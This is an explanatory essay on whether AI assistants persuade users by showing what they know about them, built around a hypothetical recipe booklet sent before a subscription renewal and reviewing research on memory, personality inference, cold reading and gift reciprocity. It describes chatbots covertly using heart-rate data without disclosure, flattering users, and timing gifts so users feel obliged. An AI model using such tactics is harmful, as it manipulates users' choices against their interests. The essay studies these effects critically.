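# Can an AI persuade people by showing that it understands them?

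## What does it mean for an AI to show that it knows someone?

Personalised persuasion means using information about a particular person to influence what that person believes or does. Salespeople, doctors and political campaigns did it long before computers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make it cheap, and the companies that run these chatbots now let them store memories about each user and use them in later answers. Most experiments in the field test messages that an AI has tailored using personal information. Researchers know much less about cases where the AI shows the person what it knows about them, through a present, a favour or an apt remark, and this itself makes the person more willing to agree.

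Suppose Ines has used the same AI assistant for a year, mostly for work emails and shopping lists, but has occasionally mentioned her late grandmother's cooking. In March she said the dumplings had caraway in them. In June, while asking about oven temperatures, she complained that nobody ever wrote down the plum cake recipe. In the autumn, while getting help with a speech for a family gathering, she described the soup her grandmother made when someone was ill. Without being asked, the assistant then gives her a booklet of nine of her grandmother's recipes, reconstructed from such remarks, with a note wherever it had to guess a quantity. A week later it asks her to renew her subscription. Does the booklet make her more likely to renew, and if so, why?

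Saying that the assistant "knows" Ines is shorthand for saying that it has a *user model*, which is whatever its memory system has stored or inferred about her. The booklet is *displayed knowledge*, meaning a gift, favour or remark that shows a person that the AI knows something about them. It is also an *apt gift*, one whose value comes largely from how well it fits the recipient. Ines's neighbour would find its nine recipes vague and meant for someone else.

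### Showing knowledge and using it quietly

A system could also use the same user model without producing a booklet. It might infer from the same remarks that Ines hates losing family things, and write a renewal reminder that emphasizes the year of conversations she would lose. To her, it would look like an ordinary reminder. This is *covert tailoring*, which means using knowledge about a person to shape a message without showing them that knowledge.

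In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot could show that it knew someone only through its tone. Twenty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets and argued with the chatbot, which opposed opinions they had picked themselves. In half of the conversations, it received the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer their state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. Participants did not know during the first two of their four conversations that the chatbot could receive this data.

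In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) did nearly the reverse. Their chatbot argued for a particular ranking of three stocks. For half of the 240 participants, it was told to tie every reply to a concrete fact about the user's life, such as their job or income band, and to name the fact. These participants rated how tailored the advice seemed at 5.57 on a seven-point scale, against 3.39 among those who got the plain version. But the chatbot both displayed the facts and used them to frame its arguments, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. Participants had also typed those facts into a questionnaire in the same session, so hearing them repeated is much less uncanny than the plum cake example.

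Research on tailored health and marketing messages has terms for this distinction. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) draws on a taxonomy by Hawkins and colleagues that distinguishes between signalling to people that a message is meant for them and matching its content to their situation. The quiet reminder only matches its content to Ines's situation, while the booklet mostly signals that it is meant for its reader.

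Flattery differs from displayed knowledge because it needs no user model. One version of the assistant that Yazan and colleagues tested opened its replies with praise such as "Great question", whoever was asking. Flattery can still use personal details. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, describes a woman who told her AI boyfriend that she gives up on things easily, and it replied that giving up is a way of taking responsibility for oneself. Flattery aims to make people feel good about themselves, while displayed knowledge can be unflattering, as when an assistant points out that its user has abandoned three diets since January.

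Ordinary useful personalisation is harder to distinguish from an AI showing that it knows someone. Rahman and colleagues mention a personal finance feature that OpenAI introduced in June 2026, which can use someone's stored location and salary to better answer their question about saving money. Likewise, Ines expects the assistant to remember her nut allergy when she asks for a recipe, and would be annoyed if it forgot. The booklet goes well beyond anything she requested, and the excess draws her attention to how much the system has kept. The difference is one of degree, and many real cases will fall in between.

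### Four routes from the booklet to the renewal

Ines may feel that she owes something. The *reciprocity norm* is the social rule that people should return the benefits they receive, and renewing is the one thing the assistant has asked of her. Hiniker and colleagues list reciprocity among the social habits that chatbot designs can exploit. If she renews only because she feels indebted, her opinion of the assistant need not change. The fit of the gift then matters only because it makes the gift worth more to her, and a free month of service that she valued equally should make her just as likely to renew.

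She may instead feel recognised. *Felt recognition* is a person's sense that another party sees and understands who they are. It could lead Ines to like or trust the assistant more, and so to agree to what it asks. A passing remark about the caraway might be enough, without a gift. Hiniker and colleagues list the wish to feel seen and understood among those that excessive praise from chatbots exploits. They quote a user who complained to ChatGPT about the way "you frickin seduce me" into considering another subscription. This is one person's complaint about being charmed, and there is no record of whether the user paid for the subscription, but it is close to Ines's situation.

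Ines may instead take the booklet as evidence that the assistant is competent. This could be a reasonable conclusion, since rebuilding a cake from a handful of remarks is hard. Her sister, whom the assistant has never dealt with, might be just as impressed. The impression becomes a problem if Ines applies it to unrelated subjects. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises the standard psychological models, in which people who lack the time or ability to weigh arguments rely more on cues such as the apparent expertise of the source. Ines could therefore give more weight to the assistant's advice on a mortgage because it did well with a plum cake, even though the cake is little evidence that the advice is good.

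The easiest route to explain is that Ines receives an argument that suits her better. A subscriber to an assistant with memory is partly paying for the memory, and the booklet is a sample of what that memory can do. If the reminder adds that another year would leave time for the Christmas baking, Ines has a reason to renew that would not move most other customers. Covert tailoring could provide much of this benefit too, since a reason can suit her even if the system doesn't reveal how it found it.

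All four could operate at once. But the booklet may also feel intrusive, which would make it less persuasive. Ines made those remarks in passing, some of them while grieving, and never asked anyone to collect them. When the renewal request arrives, the present may start to look like bait. Psychologists call it *reactance* when people resist because they feel their freedom to choose is under pressure. Unease about privacy is slightly different, and could arise even without a request.

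Showing knowledge of someone can make an AI less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues had an assistant argue against expert advice on a fictional flood-defence budget, and in some versions it announced that it would explain things "based on your background in" the participant's field or hobby. On its own, this made the assistant less persuasive than a neutral version with no personal references. Participants may have found the references intrusive, but it may also be that explaining flood barriers through someone's hobby is clumsy.

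Some of these routes look closer to manipulation than others. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" for any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents things, in ways likely to make the person's decisions worse. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) builds on the same framework. By this distinction, telling Ines truthfully what another year of memory would be good for is rational persuasion, while timing a present so that she feels too guilty to refuse is manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the two are hard to separate in practice. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*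 (2025) notes that philosophers also dispute whether manipulation has to be hidden, which matters for a booklet that sits in plain view.

### What counts as an effect

Renewing a subscription is a form of *compliance*, which means doing what someone asks, such as donating, buying or disclosing something, whether or not your beliefs change. *Attitude change* is a change in what a person believes or favours. Researchers often measure it by having people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. Either can happen without the other. Ines could renew out of guilt while thinking no better of the assistant, or she could come to adore it but let the subscription lapse because money is tight.

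Chatbots' effects on people's attitudes do seem to differ from their effects on people's actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade British adults to sign real petitions, and in the second of two experiments the share who signed rose by 19.7 percentage points. The strategies that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signatures. Of the eight strategies, giving people a lot of information about the issue had the largest effect on attitudes and the smallest on signatures. Eight strategies are a small sample for a correlation, but the 15 conditions in the first experiment showed no relationship either.

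*Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* provides evidence on the other side. It draws on 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, and reports that messages' relative effectiveness was strikingly similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. So attitudes may be a fair guide when choosing between two wordings of a message. But a present is a less usual variation than a change of wording, and it can make people feel indebted and renew without changing their opinions. The booklet's effect on renewals is therefore best measured by counting renewals.

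Counting renewals is still not enough, because many subscribers would renew without the booklet. Suppose a company picks subscribers at random, giving 1,000 of them a personal booklet and another 1,000 nothing. In the first group 660 renew, and in the second 600 do. The second group is the *control group*, which shows roughly how many people to expect to renew without the booklet. The effect is 66% minus 60%, or 6 *percentage points*. An advertisement could accurately describe the same result as a 10% increase in renewals.

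What the 6 points measure depends largely on what the control group gets. If it gets nothing, they combine the effects of feeling indebted, feeling recognized, seeing that the assistant is competent, receiving something that suits them, and being reminded that the assistant exists. Giving the control group a handsome booklet of popular recipes would isolate the value of the personal fit. Giving it a reminder that was tailored to each person without appearing to be would come closer to isolating the effect of showing people that the assistant knows them.

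The same result can seem larger or smaller depending on how it is reported. In the stock-ranking experiment, 35.0% of people who got the plain chatbot changed their ranking afterwards, against 59.2% of those whose chatbot named facts about their lives. That is a gap of 24.2 percentage points, or 29 more people out of 120. It also means the second group was 1.7 times as likely to change. Rahman and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.76 for the same difference, which sounds larger.

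With attitudes, "points" usually means points on a scale, averaged over everybody. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used a 0 to 100 scale to compare people who had a persuasive conversation about a policy with people who chatted to an AI about a neutral topic. Elite competitive debaters moved average agreement by 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and AI beat the debaters by a further 4.6. A shift of 10 on this scale does not mean that one person in ten switched sides. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likens it to going from mildly opposed to lukewarm.

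Besides attitude change and compliance, studies in this literature very often measure how persuasive people say they found something. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, classes these ratings as proxies, since a reader can rate a message as very persuasive without changing their view. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the ratings may overstate success, and uses the outcome closest to real change from each study it pools.

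People's ratings of how effective messages are can correlate with their attitudes without showing which message persuades more. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* pooled 40 results and found a correlation of .41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude. But some people may score high on both measures and others low on both, whatever they read. This alone would produce a sizeable correlation, even if the message with the better average rating changed fewer minds.

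This gap also appears in chatbot experiments. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people discussed a contested topic with an assistant that took one side. They found the assistant more persuasive when it already agreed with them, but changed their opinions more when it did not. Some of that change could have happened without persuasion, because people who give a strong answer once tend to give a milder one when asked again, and the experiment had no neutral conversation for comparison. In the headset study, the secret signals raised persuasiveness ratings from 2.33 to 3.75 out of 7. After participants heard about the sensing, the advantage in ratings shrank to 0.33, but Wei and colleagues found no evidence that the effect on opinions had changed. The study had only 24 participants, and because they were always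 told about the sensing halfway through, tiredness could explain some of the drop.

Ratings of how much people like and trust a chatbot can also fail to show its effect on their choices. Rahman and colleagues' participants moved towards the chatbot's ranking when it named facts about their lives, and they said they felt more influenced, but their ratings of its trustworthiness, likeability, intelligence and correctness did not detectably differ. A company that checked on its booklets by asking Ines how much she liked and trusted the assistant could miss an effect on renewals.

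## How does an AI learn about a person, and how accurate must it be?

Ines's assistant could make the booklet only because, in the autumn, it had access to a remark about caraway from March. A language model by itself keeps nothing once a conversation ends. It writes each reply from the text it is given, which engineers call its *context*. Other software provides the memory by saving material from old conversations and putting some of it into the context of new ones.

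### From a remark to a reply

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the June 2026 announcement of a new memory system for ChatGPT, describes two ways of saving information about users. Since April 2024, ChatGPT has been able to write short notes about the user, called saved memories, during a conversation. Since April 2025, a background process called dreaming has also gone through past chats and picked out what might be useful later.

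With saved memories, Ines's remark in March might have produced the note "User's grandmother put caraway in her dumplings". Dreaming could combine mentions of the dumplings, the cake and the soup into a note that Ines misses her grandmother's cooking and wishes she had the recipes, although no single conversation contained that. The 2026 version also updates notes as time passes, so an upcoming trip to Singapore becomes a past one. OpenAI warns users that a saved memory can remain after the chat it came from is deleted.

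Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* explains that saved memories are short enough for the software to add to the context of a new chat. A whole mailbox is far too long for that. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* calls this the "context packing problem", and part of the company's solution is to let the model search for the one email or photo it needs to answer a question.

The model then writes its reply with this material alongside the question, and the user may not notice. In OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, someone who once said they like Thai food later asks what to have for lunch, and ChatGPT may take the old remark into account. If it suggests a green curry without mentioning the remark, the tailoring is covert. OpenAI's sample itinerary for Singapore is more openly tailored, recommending restaurants with proper tables over the city's food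 halls "because you dislike cramped solo seating". So ordinary travel advice already displays knowledge of the user, without anyone designing it to please them.

Newer assistants also learn from things that people never told them. In January 2026, Google launched Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its Gemini assistant use a person's Gmail, photos, searches and YouTube history if they turn it on. It can read a number plate off an old photo, according to Fortune (2026), or plan a family holiday around past trips. When someone asks about a purchase, it can combine details from Gmail with tastes inferred from YouTube, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini just pulled further ahead of ChatGPT*. By October it was also suggesting restaurants to drivers, Priyadarshini (2026) reported in *Google is making Gemini smarter behind the wheel*. OpenAI took a similar step in August, letting paying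 users set ChatGPT to start a task whenever a new Gmail message arrives, according to its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026).

A receipt is better evidence that someone bought a fishing rod than that they like fishing, since the rod may have been a gift. Purchases and emails therefore give an assistant more facts about a person, but also more chances to misinterpret them. They also give the company more information to use in selling. Sattelberg (2026) reported in *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* that the same feature will supply data for Google's advertising when people switch it on.

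### What ChatGPT's notes contain

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the saved memories of real ChatGPT users. Eighty people, nearly all from Europe and the United States, requested their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donated them. Sixty-five of them had saved memories, 2,050 in total. ChatGPT created 96% of these memories unprompted, 52% held psychological insights, and 84% were directly grounded in what the user had said. These figures describe where the memories came from and what they contained, but don't establish how well ChatGPT understands people.

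The researchers got the 96% by searching the message before each note for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found a request in only 84 cases. This search would miss a request such as "from now on, keep your answers short", so the true share of requests is probably a little higher. Larger samples gave similar results. Garimella found signs of a request in 0.6% of 12,112 notes from 766 users. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, allowed for typing errors and for requests in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and still classed over 95% of notes as automatic. These figures don't measure whether the notes are accurate, but they suggest that many people don't know what the system has kept about them, which could make a later reference to it more surprising.

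The 52% figure covers notes that mention any mental state. Nearly three-quarters of these record a desire, defined in the study to include any preference or goal. One note recorded something intimate, a user's fear of failure when making career decisions, but a wish to eat better would count too. Garimella found that about 65% of notes contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how someone likes to work.

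The 84% is the average share of a note's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history. The average falls to 47% when the comparison includes only the message that triggered the note. A note can also share most of its words with the history and still be wrong. If Ines writes "my sister can't eat nuts", the note "User can't eat nuts" takes three of its four words from her message but is false. The history also included earlier notes, so an old mistake could count as support for a new one.

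In their other, more informative test, Dash and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether each of ChatGPT's notes followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted "User likes Nirvana". That is a sensible guess, but the user could have been asking for someone else, such as a teenage child. Some notes were rated too low because their information came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see.

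The researchers compared the notes with the chats, not with the users' lives, so a note could pass this test and still be false. If someone claims to be a nurse to get franker medical answers, the note "User is a nurse" matches the chat but is wrong about the person. A note can also be true at first and become false later. More than a fifth of the 179,057 conversations that Zaman and Hoque analysed contained personal health information, and they found that ChatGPT's notes tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. If you slept badly for a week before an exam and an assistant asks about your insomnia a year later, it isn't showing that it knows you.

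These error rates matter more for a booklet than for a single remark. Suppose the assistant drew on nine notes at random, and each had a 9% chance of being weakly supported or worse. If the errors were independent, the chance that all nine notes were sound would be 0.91⁹, or about 43%, so the booklet would more likely than not contain at least one unsound note. A careful system would choose its better-supported notes or mark its guesses, as Ines's assistant did.

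Both audits used data from before June 2026 and looked only at saved memories, so they can't show how accurate the newer background summaries are. OpenAI's own tests suggest that memory has improved. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* says that factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%. ChatGPT still fails to use roughly one fact in six when it should. For a present, forgetting a detail does less harm than getting one wrong, because Ines won't notice that the assistant failed to find a tenth recipe, but she will notice if it puts cumin in the dumplings.

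### Guessing what the user never said

An assistant could also try to infer Ines's personality. Psychologists commonly describe personality with the *Big Five* traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (roughly, a tendency to worry). Researchers test a model by having it estimate these traits from someone's words, then comparing the estimates with the person's answers to a questionnaire.

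Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, had three models estimate personality traits from interviews in which 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The best result was a correlation of 0.25, for conscientiousness, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At that level, the estimates account for about 6% of the variation in the trait (0.25 squared). No model got above 0.15 on the other four traits. Transcripts of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) gave better correlations than either 100 tokens or the full interview.

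These results may understate what current systems can do. The models were small ones from 2025, and the questionnaire had only ten questions, two per trait, which makes the scores noisy and lowers any correlation with them. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites earlier studies that found somewhat higher correlations, 0.29 to 0.33 for Facebook posts and about 0.25 to 0.40 for other writing. Even a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation. A current model with a year of conversations might do a good deal better than a small one with a single interview, but these studies don't show how much better.

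A single clue can reveal a private fact such as age or location. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that removing a city's name from a text does little to hide the location if the text still mentions a unique landmark. Without such a clue, accuracy varies greatly with the material. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Gemini guessed facts about people from the adverts they had seen online. It got their age bracket right 41% of the time, compared with 21% for always choosing the most common bracket. It got gender right 76% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing, and party preference 42% of the time. But in *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), which used synthetic profiles, six models working from text alone scored between 2.6 and 13.1 out of 100 on age and below 6 on income.

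Such percentages also depend on what researchers count as correct. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) accepts an age within five years of the true one, and reports location accuracy for both the model's first guess and its top three. If someone lives in Qatar and the model guesses Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain, in that order, it is correct only by the top-three measure. That might be accurate enough for an advertiser, but an assistant that asked the person how they were enjoying Kuwait would show that it didn't know where they lived.

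Assistants are much better at repeating what people have told them than at working out who they are. The booklet mostly relies on repeating what people have said. Covert tailoring would require working out someone's personality, and if that estimate is nearly random, the tailored message can't fit them much better than a generic one would.

### Descriptions that fit everybody

People can feel that a description fits them even when it wasn't tailored to them. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer published an experiment on 39 of his students. They took a personality test, and a week later he gave them all the same profile, taken largely from an astrology book, but presented it as individual. The profile included statements that they had unused abilities, were critical of themselves, and were sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. On average, the students rated how well it described them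 at about 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5.

The students showed what psychologists now call the *Barnum effect*, people's tendency to accept vague, general descriptions as accurate accounts of themselves in particular. Most of the statements probably were true of them, but the students mistakenly treated a description that was true of nearly everybody as evidence that the test had worked.

Zhu and colleagues' results show how easily this could happen with an AI. Their models' estimates were usually within one point of people's own scores on a five-point scale, but agreement was barely better than chance once the researchers allowed for how common each score was. An assistant that told its users they were fairly conscientious but sometimes put things off would please most of them without having learned anything about them. So when people rate an AI's reading of their personality as accurate, that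 alone isn't evidence that it is. A fair test would also give some participants a reading of someone else and check whether they rated their own higher.

Forer's experiment shows that a profile needs very little accuracy to make people feel accurately described. Forer never asked the students to do or believe anything else afterwards, so the experiment didn't test whether that feeling would persuade someone to, for example, renew a subscription. He was also their teacher, which may have made them more inclined to trust the profile.

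Fortune-tellers and stage mentalists exploit the same weakness in *cold reading*, which means appearing to know a stranger without gathering any information beforehand. The reader starts with clues such as age, clothes and accent, and makes guesses that are likely to be right. A good guess leaves the client to fill in the details. The reader watches the client's reaction, builds on the guesses the client accepts, and moves quickly past the misses. Afterwards the client tends to remember the hits, and may forget having supplied many of them.

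A chatbot can see Ines's spelling, what she asks about and how she responds, though it can't see her clothes. If it makes a vague guess, such as "it sounds as though something in the family has been weighing on you", she may well explain what. With memory switched on, the system could then save the specific facts she gave and mention them a month later. Performers call it *hot reading* when they secretly collect facts about a client before the show. The booklet is closer to hot reading, except that Ines provided the facts herself.

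### What a specific detail is evidence of

The caraway and Forer's profile might both make Ines feel that something knows her, but they are very different as evidence. One way to compare them is by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more likely a correct remark would be from a source that had information about her than from one that was guessing.

Suppose 90% of people would agree that they are harder on themselves than others realise. A stranger who says this to Ines has a 90% chance of being right, and a source that knew her perfectly would have at most a 100% chance. The source is at most about 1.1 times as likely to be right as the stranger, so the remark is almost no evidence that whoever made it knows her. Now suppose that a stranger guessing the unusual ingredient in her grandmother's dumplings would say caraway one time in 200, while an assistant with a note from March would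 get it right 95% of the time. The assistant is 190 times as likely to be right as the stranger (0.95 divided by 0.005). If Ines had thought the odds were ten to one against the assistant having kept anything about the dumplings, the correct answer should change them to 19 to one in favour.

The number of guesses also matters. A cold reader who guessed 20 different ingredients, with the same chance each time, would name the right one about 10% of the time. If Ines forgot the 19 misses, she would still feel as though the odds had shifted by a factor of 190, when the real factor was closer to 10. An assistant can benefit from the same kind of selection if it mentions only the notes it has most support for.

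A specific remark is also riskier to make than a general one. If the assistant wrongly says cumin, Ines knows immediately. If it says she is hard on herself and she disagrees, it can reply that a self-critical person would say that. So an assistant can seem perceptive with very little accuracy if it sticks to generalities, but it has to be right about nearly every specific detail it mentions.

The mention of caraway is strong evidence only that the system stored a remark and found it again, which a plain text search could also do. The booklet as a whole is better evidence of skill, but neither is much evidence that the assistant aims to serve Ines's interests or that she should renew.

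If she remembers mentioning the caraway, she may take its appearance in the booklet's recipe as a sign that the assistant keeps good notes, but if she has forgotten, she may think the assistant understood something about her family without being told.

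## Do gifts make people feel they owe something?

Ines now has nine recipes she didn't pay for, and a week later the assistant asks her to renew. If people generally feel bound to repay what they receive, she might renew for that reason alone, whether or not she thinks the assistant understands her family.

*You Owe Me*, by the economists Malmendier and Schmidt (2012), traces this idea to early anthropology. Bronisław Malinowski described 80 forms of exchange among the Trobriand Islanders of the western Pacific and concluded that all of them rested on reciprocity. Marcel Mauss argued in a 1924 essay that people in "archaic" societies were obliged to give, to accept what others gave them, and to repay it. The duty to accept matters because people who could freely refuse gifts could avoid owing anything. Ines had no chance to refuse the booklet, because the assistant had finished it before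 she heard of it.

In 1960 the sociologist Alvin Gouldner made the broader claim that the reciprocity norm is universal. At a minimum, the norm is that people should help, and not harm, those who have helped them. Gouldner thought that people often internalise it, so they return favours even when nobody is watching and they expect nothing more. How much someone owes depends on how badly they needed the help, what the giver could spare, why the giver gave it and whether the giver had a choice. Ines badly wanted the recipes, but by most of these standards she owes little, because a booklet costs the company next to nothing and the company wants her money.

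### A drink and some postcards

In an experiment published in 1971, the psychologist Dennis Regan paired each participant with another student, who was secretly working for him. Sometimes this student brought the participant a Coke, sometimes the experimenter brought Cokes for both of them, and sometimes nobody got a drink. The student then asked the participant to buy raffle tickets to help fund a new gym at his old high school. According to the blog *Behaviour Change* (2015), participants bought an average of 1.73 tickets when the student had brought the Coke, 1.08 when the experimenter had, and 0.92 when nobody had.

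Getting a drink from the experimenter therefore added only 0.16 of a ticket. Getting it from the student who was selling the tickets added another 0.65, which is hard to explain if a free Coke just puts people in a good mood. Participants may still have worried about looking mean to someone in the same room. *The Effect of a Favor on Public and Private Compliance* (Whatley, Webster and colleagues, 1999) separated the public consequences of repaying a small favour from the private ones in an experiment with 166 undergraduates. Malmendier and Schmidt cite the experiment as confirmation that people often internalise the norm. That matters for Ines because she can cancel a subscription without facing anyone.

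In the best-known test outside the laboratory, *Charitable Giving as a Gift Exchange*, Falk (2004) worked with a children's charity that was sending its Christmas appeal to 9,846 addresses, mostly in Zurich. The letter asked for money for schools for street children in Dhaka. A randomly chosen third of the recipients got only the letter. Another third also got a postcard of a child's painting, with an envelope, and the rest got four postcards and four envelopes. The letter described the cards as a gift from the children of Dhaka, which people could keep or pass on.

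Of those who got no card, 12% donated, compared with 14% of those who got one and 21% of those who got four. Falk describes the difference between no card and four cards as a 75% increase. The exact numbers of letters and donors put it closer to 70%, or 8.5 percentage points, which is still a very large effect for a small gift. Excluding donations above 500 Swiss francs, the charity raised 40,877 francs from the four-card group and 24,673 from the group without cards. Sending four cards to every address would have cost about 4,800 francs.

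A card could also work by drawing attention to the letter. Falk replies that four cards can't attract much more attention than one, yet they brought in far more donors. This is reasonable, though a fat envelope is harder to throw away unopened, and children's paintings remind people who the money is for. Donation sizes also hint at obligation. In the four-card group, 79% of donations were for 60 francs or less, compared with 72% in the group without cards. This would fit with some people giving just enough to feel they had repaid the gift, although Falk stresses that the differences are small.

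Everyone in the experiment got the same kind of present, so the results can't show whether a gift chosen for each donor would have worked better.

### How long the effect lasts

Regan's participants got the request soon after the drink, and the Zurich donors found the gift and the request in one envelope, but Ines has had her booklet for a week. Gneezy and List (2006), in *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work*, tested how quickly the effect of a gift wears off by hiring students for one-time jobs and giving some of them an unexpected raise.

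In the first job, 19 students who had signed up for $12 an hour spent six hours entering details of library books into a database. After hearing what the task involved, nine of them learned that they would get $20 instead. In the first 90 minutes, these nine entered an average of 51.7 books each, while the others entered 40.7. The two groups did not differ significantly for the rest of the day. In the second job, 23 students went door to door raising money for a research centre. Before lunch, those who got a surprise raise from $10 to $20 an hour collected $11.00 an hour, while the others collected $6.40. After lunch, the figures were $7.03 and $6.63.

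The raise was poor value for the employer even while it increased output. In those first 90 minutes, the employer paid about 58 cents in wages per book in the group with the raise and 44 cents in the other group. Gneezy and List conclude that they would have got more done by spending the same budget on ordinary wages.

Groups of nine and ten people are too small to rule out a modest effect that lasted all day. The students who worked harder in the morning may also have been more tired by the afternoon, even if they still felt grateful. Ines only has to click a button, so tiredness wouldn't stop her, but she could easily get used to owning the recipes.

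Falk's experiment also provides some evidence about whether a gift's effect lasts. At the end of February, about twelve weeks after the Christmas letter, the charity asked the same people to support poor mothers with small children. Of those who had received four cards at Christmas, 8.6% donated, compared with 9.6% of those who had received none. The difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the cards were still helping. Some people may have felt that they had already repaid the gift. Neither experiment tested a delay close to one week.

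### A gift that fooled nobody

When the renewal request arrives, Ines will probably guess what the booklet was for, but Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment suggests that it may influence her anyway.

Students in Munich played a buying game for 20 rounds. In each round, a decision maker chose one of two products for a client and earned 20 tokens whichever she picked. The products were simple lotteries, so it was usually easy to tell which was better. Before she chose, one of the two sellers could keep a token or give it to her, which doubled it to two. The seller didn't yet know what the products would be, so a gift was no evidence of quality. Neither the sellers nor the client found out which product she had chosen, and everyone played with new people in the next round. A selfish decision maker therefore had nothing to gain from returning the favour.

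Decision makers chose one seller's product 34.2% of the time in a version without gifts, 67.9% of the time after that seller gave them a gift, and only 21.2% of the time when the seller could have given them a token but kept it. Some of the products were so much worse than the alternative that no sensible client would want them. Decision makers almost never bought these in the version without gifts, but they bought them 48.6% of the time after a gift.

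Nearly all the decision makers believed the sellers wanted to influence them, and most did not think the sellers were trying to be nice. They also knew roughly how much harm they were doing. On average they estimated that they had chosen what the client wanted in 64.0% of rounds, and the true figure was 63.9%. But they thought other decision makers had done worse. Malmendier and Schmidt compare this with a survey of young American hospital doctors, in which 39% thought gifts from drug companies affected their own prescribing and 84% thought they affected other doctors' prescribing.

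Telling the client about the gift and the decision made little difference to what decision makers did. The result also held in a larger sample. *You owe me* (2017), the American Economic Association's summary of the published paper, reports a total of 740 students.

Ines differs from these decision makers because she is spending her own money. In another version of the game, there was no client and decision makers kept whatever their lottery paid. Gifts still raised the giver's share of sales, to 54.8%, but people almost never accepted a much worse product for the sake of two tokens. So Ines might stay because of the booklet if the assistant is only slightly worse value than its competitors, but she will probably leave if it is much worse. The booklet would be more worrying if she were choosing an assistant for her employer.

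Real gifts usually come with complications that the game removed. Patients on the Chinese medical website Haodf.com can send virtual gifts to the doctors who answer their questions. Peng, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Consequences of Gift Giving in Online Health Communities on Physician Service Quality*, analysed 3,154 of these gifts and found that doctors wrote more detailed replies to patients who had sent one. But the patients decided when to give, and those who did may have had more complicated illnesses or already found an unusually attentive doctor. The gifts are also worth money to the doctors and improve their standing on the site, so a doctor might write more in the hope of getting another.

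### Thank-you gifts that lower donations

Charities often promise donors a gift, such as a mug or a tote bag. *The counterintuitive effects of thank-you gifts on charitable giving* (Newman and Shen, 2012) reports six experiments with more than 1,300 adults, which found that such offers reduced donations, although people expected them to increase donations. In one experiment, the median person was willing to give $25 without a gift and $20 with one, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *A gift for your donation?* The quality of the gift didn't seem to matter. A five-dollar pen did no better than a 75-cent one, and a box of chocolates did no better than an ugly tie.

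Newman's explanation is that people enjoy giving partly because it is selfless, and getting a pen in return spoils this. In support, Newman and Shen found that the gift did less harm when they described it in a way that fitted an altruistic motive.

Fang and Bian (2022), in *Another reason for the counterintuitive effects of thank-you gifts on charitable giving*, suspected a more mundane explanation, that donors think their money will pay for tote bags. Newman and Shen had rejected this after asking people what share of the charity's income they thought went on overheads. Fang and Bian object that bags would be a tiny part of overheads, and that donors might still resent paying for them.

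To test this, they repeated one of the original experiments with 300 Californians, asking how much of a possible $95 prize each would give to Save the Children. Without a gift, 87% were willing to give something, compared with 76% when they were offered a tote bag. The figure rose to 89% when people also read that a local business had supplied the bags for free.

The evidence for this explanation is suggestive but not strong. The average amounts were $28.76, $24.01 and $27.93, which did not differ significantly when all three groups were tested together. Fang and Bian then compared the groups in pairs using one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a significant result. The shares of people who gave anything are more convincing, because differences that large would turn up only about 3% of the time if the three groups were really alike. Fang and Bian accept that both explanations could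 be true.

Other experiments, such as a field test at a university by Eckel, Herberich and Meer (2016), have found that thank-you gifts had no clear effect on donations. Chao and Fisher (2022), in *Self-Interested Giving*, offer a partial explanation for these mixed results. In their laboratory experiments, gifts often increased donations to charities that people did not rate highly, but for charities that people already liked, many of the same gifts had no effect on donations or reduced them. They suggest that a gift makes donors think more about what they get in return. If this applies to subscriptions, a company would gain more by giving its booklets to less devoted users than by saving them for its most devoted ones.

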